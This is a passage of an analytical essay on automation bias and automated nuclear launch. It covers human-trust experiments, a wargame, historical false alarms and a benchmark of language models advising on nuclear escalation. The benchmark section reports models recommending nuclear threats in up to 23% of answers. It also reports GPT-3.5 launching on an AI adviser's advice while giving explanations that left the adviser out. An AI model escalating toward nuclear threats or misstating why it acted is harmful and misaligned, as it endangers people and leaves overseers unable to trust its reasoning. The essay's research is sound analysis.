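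Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, leads people to reject a machine's output even when it is good. Both have led to deaths. In 2003, two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute them partly to faults in the automatic identification of aircraft and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

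### Friend or foe

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn ran an aircraft identification experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including Russia, China, Britain and the United States. Participants looked at pictures and decided from the wings and tail whether each aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which they had only seven or ten seconds and could not see every feature clearly. In most of these rounds, an adviser then gave its own identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

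They measured reliance by how often people changed their answer after hearing the advice, which happened 23 percent of the time. Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased, measured by an index that combined quiz questions, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

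The evidence for the drop at the top of the index is weak. The published coefficients put the 16 percent at a perfect score, which nobody had. At 0.86, the highest score anyone achieved, the same curve gives about 20 percent, the same rate as for people with no background in AI. Some of the advice was also right, so changing an answer did not always mean misplaced trust. Better evidence that knowledge helps comes from people who had done badly in the practice rounds. As their background in AI increased, the share of their changes that corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

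People who distrusted AI paid little attention to what the researchers told them about its testing. Those with above-average trust were substantially more likely to follow an AI if they were told it had been extensively tested. If this carries over to weapons, a government's announcement that it has thoroughly tested a launch system will mostly reassure people already inclined to accept one.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, who will become army officers. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 took part in return for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants counted as showing automation bias if they switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong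 in the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture would have been enough to answer correctly.

| | Public, 2022 | West Point cadets, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on the index of AI background | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Automation bias, share of rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Automation bias when the advice was wrong, adjusted | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Algorithm aversion, share of rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

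The 9.0 percent is a share of 1,592 rounds. The 702 people played five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions had an AI adviser, so about 1,560 rounds should have included AI advice, right or wrong. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice was right and there was no mistake to follow. The adjusted figures cover only rounds with wrong advice and take account of age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. They better show how often people followed a bad recommendation, which was almost one time in five for the public and one in twelve for the cadets.

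The same arithmetic casts doubt on the figures for algorithm aversion. If the advice was right about half the time, an aversion rate of 45 percent of all rounds means participants "rejected" about nine in ten correct recommendations. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, so someone who had already answered correctly and then heard the AI agree seems to have been counted as rejecting the advice. They describe a filter that keeps only advice that contradicted the participant, but the number of rounds is too large for that filter to have been applied. Their conclusion that cadets reject good advice as often as civilians do may be true, but these numbers don't establish it.

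The cadets' knowledge of AI does not seem to explain their better performance. They did know more, with 33 of the 236 answering both quiz questions correctly, compared with only 25 of the 9,000 people in the original survey. But when the researchers put all the factors into one statistical model, neither background in AI nor practice scores predicted automation bias. Only belonging to the West Point sample did. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets are further along the curve from the earlier experiment, past the point where a little knowledge makes people too trusting. However, the fitted curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, almost exactly the cadets' average on a slightly different index. The raw averages peak at around 0.2, which fits their explanation better.

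The difference might come from military training, the type of person who gets into West Point, or the three years between the surveys. Chatbots became widespread in that time, and a student who has caught one inventing a reference knows something about machine error that few people knew in 2022. The researchers argue that the average person's understanding has not changed enough to matter. Surveying a new sample of civilians would settle whether it has, fairly cheaply.

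People's stated views of AI also predicted their behaviour rather badly. The cadets were more excited about AI than the public and saw more benefits in it, yet they were less likely to believe it is more accurate than humans and less likely to follow it when it was wrong. Enthusiasm for a technology does not imply deference to it, which is one more reason for caution about polls that ask only about enthusiasm.

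The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser, human or AI, had supposedly undergone extensive testing. The researchers see this as a good sign, because officers should respond to evidence of reliability. But the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong, however they had described the adviser, so the "tested" advisers were no more reliable than the others. Like the cadets, an officer in a nuclear warning centre would have to rely on other people's claims about how well the software performs.

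These experiments resemble a junior operator's work much more than a president's, as Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge. They also cover only the mistake of acting on bad advice. A warning crew can also miss a real attack because the machine raised no alarm, but participants in both studies couldn't make that error because the researchers let them revise an answer only after an adviser gave advice.

### An adviser that recommends a strike

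An undergraduate thesis comes closer to the nuclear case by placing 113 people in a situation like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false. Participants read about five crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators. They had a minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance that North Korea would launch and to decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI trained on military data, but the author controlled its contents.

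After each of the first four crises, participants found out whether North Korea had launched. One group saw the AI perform well every time, while another saw it raise an absurd alarm once. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI estimated a 67 percent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

Of the participants whose AI had always performed well, 31.4 percent launched, compared with 8.8 percent of those without an AI and 9.1 percent of those who had seen the AI fail. The percentages fit groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, which would mean that 11, three and four people launched. The effect is large and statistically significant, but it depends on the choices of a few people in one test scenario.

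Familiarity with the machine therefore increased misplaced trust when all the experience was good, and a single visible failure removed that trust. This agrees with a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. This is a problem for nuclear warning because a system that correctly reports no attack every day for years gives its crew a great deal of reassuring experience, but almost none of it shows whether the system would be right if it reported an attack. The author recommends staging a catastrophic failure during training, which seems sensible and inexpensive.

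The experiment comes from a thesis, which doesn't get the scrutiny of a journal article, and 68 percent of the participants reported no relevant expertise. No group had a human adviser, so people may have deferred to anything that sounded authoritative. Oddly, about one in eleven people without any AI chose to start a nuclear war on weak evidence, perhaps because some participants didn't take the exercise very seriously. An actual officer would presumably take it more seriously, but would also be under far more stress, which tends to make people rely more on machines. The experiment could therefore overstate or understate how much officers would rely on them.

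The thesis is most useful as evidence about semi-automated systems. If a program had been right all week, a person making the final check would still stop some false alarms, but perhaps far fewer than an opponent would expect from knowing that a human had the final check.

### When the enemy can cut the line

These experiments let people accept or reject a machine's advice, but not put the machine in charge. In a wargame reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), some players came up with that idea themselves.

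The game had 580 players in 115 teams, at sites that included the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Argentina. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State" and filled roles such as head of state and defence minister. The opponent, "Other State", was equally strong and also had nuclear weapons. In the first crisis, Other State stirred up an uprising in a contested region, took control of it and threatened to use "any means" to keep it. In the second, it invaded Our State, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first. Teams wrote a plan for each crisis, and players then answered a survey about their reasons.

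The researchers varied what teams knew about hacking. Some teams learned that Other State could probably break into their nuclear command and control and stop them from launching, and that it was unclear how to fix the weakness. Others learned that they could do the same to Other State. A third group learned both, and a fourth learned neither.

| What the team learned | Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
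|---|---|---|
| It can cut the enemy's command system | 41% | 21% |
| Each side can cut the other's | 38% | 11% |
| The enemy can cut its command system | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side can | 28% | 0% |

None of the teams with only a weakness launched while they still could, though many strategists would expect a government that might soon lose its ability to launch to do so. In their surveys, about 60 percent of these players in the first crisis and 48 percent in the second said the weakness made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work. Players' overconfidence in their own hacking tools was the bigger danger. In the second crisis, 82 percent of teams that alone had such a tool used it, often alongside plans to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces. A little over 30 percent of the teams without one included it in their plans anyway.

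The groups averaged fewer than 30 teams, so 21 percent is about six teams and the exact rates mean little. The pattern is still hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of losing command makes leaders strike first.

The researchers report that this fear led many teams to try to get round the weakness by delegating launch authority to lower commanders or automating launch. One team planned to emphasise "dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another wanted to protect its command system by bringing it to an "autonomous level". A third gave some commanders the authority to retaliate against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell Other State that it had done so. A fourth planned to announce that every nuclear site, submarines included, could retaliate if the enemy used nuclear weapons or if Our State lost the war.

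Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed the game, described this behaviour to the journalist Ross Andersen for his Atlantic article *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*. The article reports that players who feared a total breakdown of command wanted to automate launch completely "with surprising regularity". Schneider found this more unsettling than delegation to officers. Players' orders seldom specified how the automation would work or whether anyone could install it before the crisis was over. She thought this was wishful thinking, and worried that leaders would use AI to reduce uncertainty without understanding the uncertainty in the algorithms.

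Neither account gives the share of vulnerable teams that wanted automation, or how much more often they chose it than teams without the weakness. The evidence is the wording of the teams' plans, which is often ambiguous. If a plan gives a submarine "authority" to retaliate, for example, either a computer or the captain might make the decision. The finding may be a good deal smaller than Schneider's remarks suggest if we count only plans that clearly remove the human.

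The plans show that teams meant delegation and automation partly as a signal, to make Other State less confident that hacking would protect it. Their triggers also went beyond retaliation for a nuclear attack. An attack on a command network might involve no explosion at all, and "we lose the war" is a very vague instruction to give a submarine that may have been out of contact for days. A government that started with a purely defensive dead hand might similarly extend it, since each extra trigger appears to deter one more thing.

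### Which loss of control people fear

The players' behaviour looks inconsistent with the polls. The players were a different group from the poll respondents and weren't polled beforehand, so nobody knows whether they changed their minds. But the same person could reasonably answer as the respondents did and act as the players did.

Suppose d is the chance that an enemy will try to destroy a country's leadership before it can retaliate, s is the share of such attacks that automatic retaliation would deter, and e is the added risk that the machine starts a war by mistake. If war is equally terrible either way, automation makes the country safer only when

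d × s > e.

The numbers here are invented. In a quiet year d might be 0.1 percent, and if automation deterred a fifth of such attacks, it would be worth having only if the added risk of an accident were below 0.02 percent, or one in 5,000. In the second crisis of the wargame, d might be 10 percent, and the acceptable accident risk would rise to one in 50. A person who thinks the machine has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing disaster should therefore reject it in the quiet year and accept it in the crisis, because their fear of the enemy has grown while their opinion of machines has stayed the same.

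The players' reasoning still has serious gaps. A crisis raises e as well as d, because software has more aircraft and missile movements to misread, and a system set up in an afternoon would be worse than one that engineers had spent years on. The players had also just learned that an enemy could get inside their nuclear command network. Giving launch decisions to software is a strange response to that news, unless the enemy can't reach the software. The scenario described a cyberattack that would stop Our State from launching. If it had described one that might feed in a false warning instead, automation would probably have looked much less attractive.

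Teams could also take comfort in automating without facing the consequences. Each crisis had a single move, with no opposing team and no umpire to work out what happened next, so no machine ever fired by mistake. For the same reason, the game can't show whether Other State would have backed down on hearing about a dead hand, and therefore provides no evidence on whether such threats work.

The players were also less senior as a group than Andersen suggests. He mentions former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers, but Schneider and colleagues report that 56 percent of players were senior professionals, 18 percent were students or in entry-level jobs, and about 16 percent had nuclear expertise. This is still a far better sample than most survey experiments have, but their article doesn't report whether the experts favored automation as much as the other players did. A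 nuclear planner who knew the history of false warnings might have been alone in arguing against it.

Discussion within a team did sometimes restrain people. One player, acting as head of state, reported that colleagues had overruled and "impeached" them for pushing to use nuclear weapons. With an automated launch system, a cabinet could have that argument only when deciding whether to switch the system on.

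Former officials also seem to think that the case for human control weakens as a war gets worse. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department, insists that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons. Once the weapons are flying, he says, "all bets are off", and AI might make many decisions, possibly including some about further nuclear use. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, agrees that a president or a successor should make the first decision, but wonders whether every later strike by an autonomous weapon would need separate approval. They also discuss the problem the players faced, since a strike on Washington might leave an unprepared official far down the line of succession with minutes to decide.

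Fear of losing command is a reason to automate retaliation, but Putin's system in the Estonian scenario would fire first. If a leader cited fear of decapitation to justify such a system, that would explain the decision to automate, but not the decision to fire first when a red line is crossed.

The fear can also be reduced without automation. Schneider and colleagues recommend command networks with fewer central hubs and more alternative routes, so that no single attack can cut everything off. Schneider (2026) later argues that highly centralised command nodes make a network efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while complexity and entanglement raise the risk of accidental or inadvertent use. On that view, a central computer with launch authority would be an especially poor solution, because it would add another hub worth attacking and make the network more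 complex.

A better game would let teams choose between a resilient network, delegation and automation, pit them against a live opponent, and occasionally make the automated system malfunction. This could directly test whether fear of accidents puts teams off automation after they have seen an accident. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls on governments and funders to support more experimental wargames on how AI influences people making hard decisions.

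### Language models as decision-makers

Some researchers have replaced human players with large language models, the programs behind chatbots. The most systematic recent study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models from American and Chinese developers on 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis or war. In those 76, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers asked every question five times and shuffled the options each time.

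The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM) of their answers; both of these models are Chinese. Almost all of these recommendations were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers. The models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. This gap may partly reflect real differences in doctrine, and the researchers avoid calling it bias.

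A model's five answers to the same question all matched for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. In 24 percent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. DeepSeek did this 42 percent of the time. A minister advised to make a nuclear threat might well get milder advice by asking again.

In other simulations, the models play against each other. Jensen and colleagues summarise one by Payne in which leading models ran opposing states in a nuclear crisis. Threats were more likely to provoke escalation than to make the other side yield. Under pressure, the models reduced their violence but never made concessions or withdrew. This suggests that a government run by such models would be hard to coerce, but it is weak evidence about human opponents, who have voters, families and cities to lose. In another study, by Touchent, some models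 recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English, which suggests that these models have no settled view on nuclear war.

The undergraduate thesis also ran its crises on two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. With no AI adviser, neither launched in the final crisis. When the adviser recommended a strike, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation did not mention the adviser and said the indicators themselves looked dangerous. The models are out of date, but the result is a warning against having one program check another, since the second could accept the first's error and add a plausible justification for it.

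Jensen and colleagues didn't ask human experts the same questions, so nobody can tell whether a nuclear-option rate of 23 percent is reckless or normal for these scenarios. Multiple-choice answers also leave out most of what advisers do, such as asking for more information or suggesting a private message to the other side. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the questions, models chose it in 19 percent of the escalation answers. Across all subjects, most of the alternatives the models proposed were listed options with conditions attached.

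These results matter most for machine advice, the kind of automation governments say they will allow. A chatbot that readily suggests nuclear threats and gives different answers on different days could distort a president's choices even without the authority to launch.

In the benchmark, a model chooses a response to a written account of a crisis, whereas the main danger with a purpose-built launch system is that its account of the crisis is false. A program that follows a fixed rule, such as firing when radar shows strike aircraft near Estonia, doesn't choose among five options. The same data will produce the same result every time, including the same mistake. The inconsistency in the benchmark comes partly from a setting that makes models vary their answers at random. An engineer could turn that setting down, but a model could still respond differently to a slightly different description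 of the same event.

A language model would also be a poor way to commit Putin to a nuclear response, because these models hardly ever recommend using nuclear weapons. The benchmark's scenarios don't involve enforcing a declared red line, but a NATO planner who had read the results might still find the threat less believable if a chatbot had the final decision. To make it believable, Putin's engineers would have to train the model to launch when the red line was crossed, or use a simple rule instead. The rule would be easier to build and easier for NATO to understand, but nothing would stop it from launching when its sensors were wrong.

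## False alarms and system failures: the record on reliability

In 2023 the British public thought that automating Putin's threat would add more than 13 percentage points to the risk of accidental nuclear use, while MPs a year later thought it would add less than two. Nobody can check either estimate directly, but records of the many false alarms raised by warning systems show what failed, who noticed, and roughly what a machine would have done instead.

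An automated system's response to an attack warning would depend on its launch rule. Under a crude rule, it would launch as soon as a command post display showed an attack, while under a stricter one it would wait until both satellites and radar indicated one, as American practice requires people to do.

### The moonrise over Norway

In 1957 the US Air Force asked for a radar network to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. It wanted 100 percent reliability and a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and the atmosphere, according to Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*. On 5 October 1960, the new radar at Thule, in Greenland, picked up echoes from the moon as it rose over Norway. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright 2015) reports that the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with a certainty of 99.9 percent.

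The warning went to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watched for attacks on North America. Time described more than a hundred unknown objects on NORAD's screens, but the computers showed no point of origin and predicted no impact points. The commander decided it was not an attack. A newspaper commentary in Amerikai Magyar Szó (1961) adds that Air Marshal Slemon, the Canadian in charge that day, asked where Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was in New York, and it seemed inconceivable that the Soviets would attack while he was there.

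Accounts differ on details. An early 1960s press report, *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U.S. Bombers to Runways*, mentions a signal of a single missile, so later accounts may be exaggerated. If the 99.9 percent figure is right, a machine set to launch above 99 percent certainty would have started a war. A machine that also required a predicted impact point would not have launched, but its designers would have had to think of that requirement. They had planned for meteors but apparently not for the moon, and they probably would not have written a rule about Khrushchev's travel plans.

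### A simulated attack and a faulty chip

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him.

NORAD's 1979 false alarm occurred while it was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack. The simulation was "inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display", according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on declassified documents. The paper calls the usual explanation, that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. NORAD's commander was unsure whether a person, a computer or both had made the mistake. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of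 money. After the alarm it got a separate test site, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by the GAO, Congress's audit agency.

In a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive, the former CIA director Robert Gates describes how the warning reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. At three in the morning, Brzezinski's military assistant called to say that about 250 missiles were on their way, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. One minute before he meant to call Carter, the assistant called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Kimball (2019) dates the calls to June 1980 instead, so it is uncertain which alarm woke Brzezinski.

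A crude automated system would have launched, but one with careful checks would not have if it took its data directly from the satellites and radars. If it took that data from NORAD's computers instead, a good enough simulation could have faked both sets.

The alarm of 3 June 1980 had a much smaller cause, a faulty chip. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

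In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) describe a false alert that began at about 2:26 a.m., when the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers phoned NORAD, which had seen no launches. Bomber crews started their engines as a precaution. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's display also showed submarine-launched missiles.

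Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a conference of senior officers, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even after NORAD had confirmed the alarm was false.

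Three days later NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault. The system produced another false attack warning, and bomber crews started their engines again. A machine at Strategic Air Command that read only NORAD's messages would have launched on both days. Two of the sensors already sent their data directly to Strategic Air Command, so a machine that compared NORAD's messages with that data would have held back. NORAD could not see what it was sending until engineers added a display afterwards.

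Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because "the human part correctly evaluated" the false information. That seems right about June 1980. No warning up to then had led to a missile attack conference, the final step, which brings in the president. But GAO officials told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, thought the outcome could have been worse if the Soviets had been testing missiles at the time or if relations had been worse. His point applies especially to automated launch systems, because a state would switch one on when relations were at their worst.

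### Petrov, real rockets and slanted reports

On 26 September 1983, sunlight reflecting off clouds caused a false Soviet satellite warning of five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted the warning because the number was suspiciously low and ground radars had picked up nothing (Depp and Scharre, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, 2024). He reported a malfunction.

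The political scientist Nathan Orlando, as summarised by the Russian-language news outlet RTVI, writes that procedure required Petrov to report the launch and that his superiors would almost certainly have ordered a strike. The claim about a strike is speculation, because his superiors could also have checked the radar. Still, the alarm came during one of the most distrustful periods of the Cold War, and Petrov's judgment made it less likely that others would make a mistake.

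An automated system that didn't wait for radar confirmation would have launched in response to the warning of five missiles. A rule to ignore attacks of fewer than a hundred missiles would have screened out this alarm, but not the one in 1979, when the screens showed thousands. A more careful system would have waited for radar, which on American timings takes about a third of the missile's flight. A government that automates because it fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of an attack has an obvious reason to skip the radar check.

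Waiting for a second sensor also does little to prevent a false alarm when the rocket is real. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and early tracking suggested that one might land in the United States. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American Trident missile. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile*, this led to the only known activation of a nuclear briefcase in response to a possible attack. President Yeltsin conferred with his advisers and concluded that the rocket was heading away from Russia. A computer could probably have worked that out faster, but a machine set to launch at the first detection would have launched before the rocket's course was known.

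Human reports can also be a source of bad data. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began a programme called VRYAN to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. It used a computer model alongside reports from officers in Western capitals, who received lists of warning signs to look for. Their superiors in Moscow wanted evidence of preparations, so the officers sent it, including reports they did not believe. The superiors could then take these reports as confirmation of their existing fears.

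In November 1983, NATO held an exercise that rehearsed a nuclear attack. Soviet commanders responded by keeping nuclear-armed aircraft in East Germany ready around the clock, according to American intelligence records described in Jones and Hoffman's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*. How much the VRYAN intelligence programme contributed to that alert is uncertain. An automated launch system that relied on VRYAN's reports could have worked as designed and still launched when no attack was coming. Adding sources would not have fixed this problem, since every officer had the same incentive to exaggerate.

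### How many alarms would be real

Even a very good warning system can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000 in a year, and the system detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm once in 100 years. In 100,000 such years there would be 100 attacks, 99 of them detected, and 1,000 false alarms, so only 99 of the 1,099 alarms, or 9 percent, would be real. All the figures in the first four rows below are invented. The last row uses the four threat assessment conferences, the step that brings in senior commanders, that American officers called in the 18 months to June 1980. No attack was under way during any of them.

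| Situation | Chance of attack in a year | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet period | 1 in 1,000 | Once in 100 years | 9% |
| Quiet period, better system | 1 in 1,000 | Once in 10,000 years | 91% |
| Crisis | 1 in 10 | Once in 100 years | 91% |
| Crisis that also confuses the sensors | 1 in 10 | Once in 10 years | 50% |
| Quiet period, alarms as frequent as in 1979–80 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.7 a year | 0.04% |

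In the third row, 91 percent of alarms would be real only because there are more real attacks to detect. The system would be no better and would raise false alarms as often as before, so the row gives less support than it seems to for switching a system on only in a crisis. If the extra aircraft, exercises and missile movements in a crisis made false alarms ten times as common, half of the alarms would be false.

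A system that runs for only 30 days also has little time to go wrong. At one false alarm in 100 years, the chance of one in that month is about 1 in 1,200. If a crisis makes false alarms ten times as common, the chance rises to about 1 in 120, and peacetime tests with the missiles disconnected would not reveal the increase. Engineers would need about 30,000 years of operation without a false alarm to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 10,000 years. They could run thousands of copies at once, but every copy would share the same design errors, such as mistaking the moon for an attack.

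People are also less reliable in a crisis, so they lose some of their advantage over a machine. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, officers doubted the 1979 warning from the beginning because tension between the superpowers was low. The answer to Slemon's question about Khrushchev would have been much more worrying if Khrushchev had been in a bunker.

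In the Estonian scenario, Putin's system would have an even harder task than detecting a missile attack, because military flights are far more common than missile launches.

The survey answers can be compared very roughly with these historical rates. If a machine had launched every time American officers called a threat assessment conference in 1979–80, the chance of a mistaken launch in any 30 days would have been about 20 percent, which is higher than the 13 points the public added for automation. But those months were unusually bad. The five best-known alarms, in 1960, 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995, were spread over 35 years and two countries. That gives a 30-day chance of about 0.6 percent for each country, which is closer to the MPs' answer.

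The risk of an accident with a particular system would depend on its launch rule and on how much a crisis degraded its data. On balance, the public's fear seems more reasonable for a system that a leader rushes into service during a war, and the MPs' calm for one with independent sensors and years of testing. However, the MPs' estimate of a 26 percent risk with Putin in charge looks far too high, because no false alarm has led to a nuclear launch.

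### New ways to fail

Some of the faults behind the old alarms had simple fixes. NORAD changed the format of its test messages and began requiring its commander to release all outgoing warnings. GAO thought the 1979 and June 1980 failures were preventable, but that misreadings like the one in March 1980 could happen again because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions." In 1985 GAO reported that false events were still occurring.

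Machine learning might cover more exceptions than hand-written rules, but training a warning algorithm would mean "relying entirely on simulated data", as Michael Horowitz told Field (2019) in *Strangelove redux*. A simulation contains only the attacks and harmless events its designers thought of, and the moonrise shows how easily people overlook a harmless one.

Learned models also make it hard to tell what a warning is based on. Depp and Scharre give the example of a program trained to spot a missile being fuelled. It could report "fueling", which is what it detected, or "preparing to launch", which is a conclusion about what the enemy intends. An officer who read "fueling" might look for more evidence, but an automated launch system would act on whichever label its designers had chosen long before the crisis.

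An enemy could also deceive the sensors. Depp and Scharre suggest using two algorithms trained on different data, so that a trick that works on one may fail on the other. The danger is easy to exaggerate, because a country rarely wants its enemy to think it is attacking and has much more reason to hide a real attack. A faked attack is more likely to come from a third party that would benefit from a war between the other two, or from an enemy who hopes that a few harmless false alarms will get the system switched off.

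Hacking is a related worry. Hays (2026) notes in *On the Precipice* that the United States is only now replacing many analogue parts of its nuclear command system with digital ones. This makes the system faster and more resilient, but exposes it to cyberattacks and supply-chain weaknesses that the older equipment did not have. In June 1980 a random fault in one chip produced a false attack warning, and inconsistent numbers revealed the error. A hacker would make the numbers consistent, so a false warning would be harder to recognize.

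Speed may be the most serious problem. When the United States would have responded mainly with bombers, leaders had time to check a warning. The early 1960s press report estimated that they would have had at least two hours before a final order. In June 1980, officers took minutes to establish that the data were false, and by then a machine that launched at once would have sent missiles that nobody could recall. Engineers could build in a delay, but a longer delay would make the system less useful against an enemy that strikes quickly.

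### Whether people do better

The record makes people look better at catching false alarms than they are. It would probably not include a mistake that led to full-scale nuclear war, because there might be no one left to record it. The famous cases also tend to be ones where a person corrected a machine, while the false signals that computers discard before anyone sees them go unreported.

Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences on possibly threatening detections in the 18 months to June 1980. None led to a mistaken launch, but officers who made a serious mistake one time in 50 would still have had about a 5 percent chance of handling all 147 without one. Most of the alarms were probably also easy to dismiss. Even a sensible person can go wrong. Brzezinski was ready to recommend retaliation on the basis of two phone calls, and he held back because of information from other sensors.

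In the flight simulator experiment that Field describes, pilots said beforehand they would not trust an automatic engine-fire warning without other evidence. They trusted it anyway, and afterwards claimed to remember evidence that had not existed.

Agahi (2026) argues in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that software could reduce false alarms. In 2024 Northrop Grumman, a defence company, was developing a program for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor, which would have helped in June 1980. Agahi cautions that detecting a launch is different from deciding whether it is a threat, which requires political knowledge the software may lack.

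The case for using software to filter warnings is stronger than the case for letting it launch weapons. If software stops 99 percent of false alarms and a person stops 99 percent of the rest, one in 10,000 gets through, compared with one in 100 with either alone. The gain is smaller in practice because people tend to accept what a machine tells them. Still, removing the person would make mistaken launches rarer only if people introduced more errors than they caught.

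People can make errors that a machine would not, such as panicking or launching without authority. In the main false alarms, however, the people involved became more cautious as they learned more, and they went no further than sending up fighters and airborne command posts.

Critics of automation often use analogies from civilian life, such as the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. In both, software pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. A crude automated launch system would similarly act on one bad input faster than people could correct it. But the analogy understates the risk, because a launch system's first failure might leave no chance to fix the fault. Airliners fly so often that the 737 MAX's fault showed up within two years, and investigators could study it and have it fixed.

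The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is a less useful comparison. American share prices plunged within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another, then recovered most of their losses almost as quickly. Two countries' launch systems might similarly react to each other's preparations, but a rapid spiral is less likely because they would almost never interact, whereas trading programs do so constantly. However, markets can pause trading and cancel trades, while a nuclear war could not be paused or undone.

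Depp and Scharre also cite Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off, as designed. The crew, confused by the readings, stalled the plane. Depp and Scharre argue that it is unrealistic to expect a person to watch a machine for hours and then spot a fault and take over. An officer with the power to override a launch system would have to keep watch, perhaps for months, and would have only minutes to recognize a fault and respond correctly.

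## What states have built, considered and promised

Unlike players in a wargame, a government that automates nuclear launch badly could lose its country. What governments have built, rejected and promised is therefore evidence of how people in power weigh the leverage of an automated launch system against the danger of losing control of it. This evidence is hard to interpret because launch procedures are secret and a government may choose not to automate simply because it has no use for such a system. The Soviet Union is the most informative case because it had a strong motive to automate fully and considered doing so, but seems to have stopped one step short.

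### How Perimeter works

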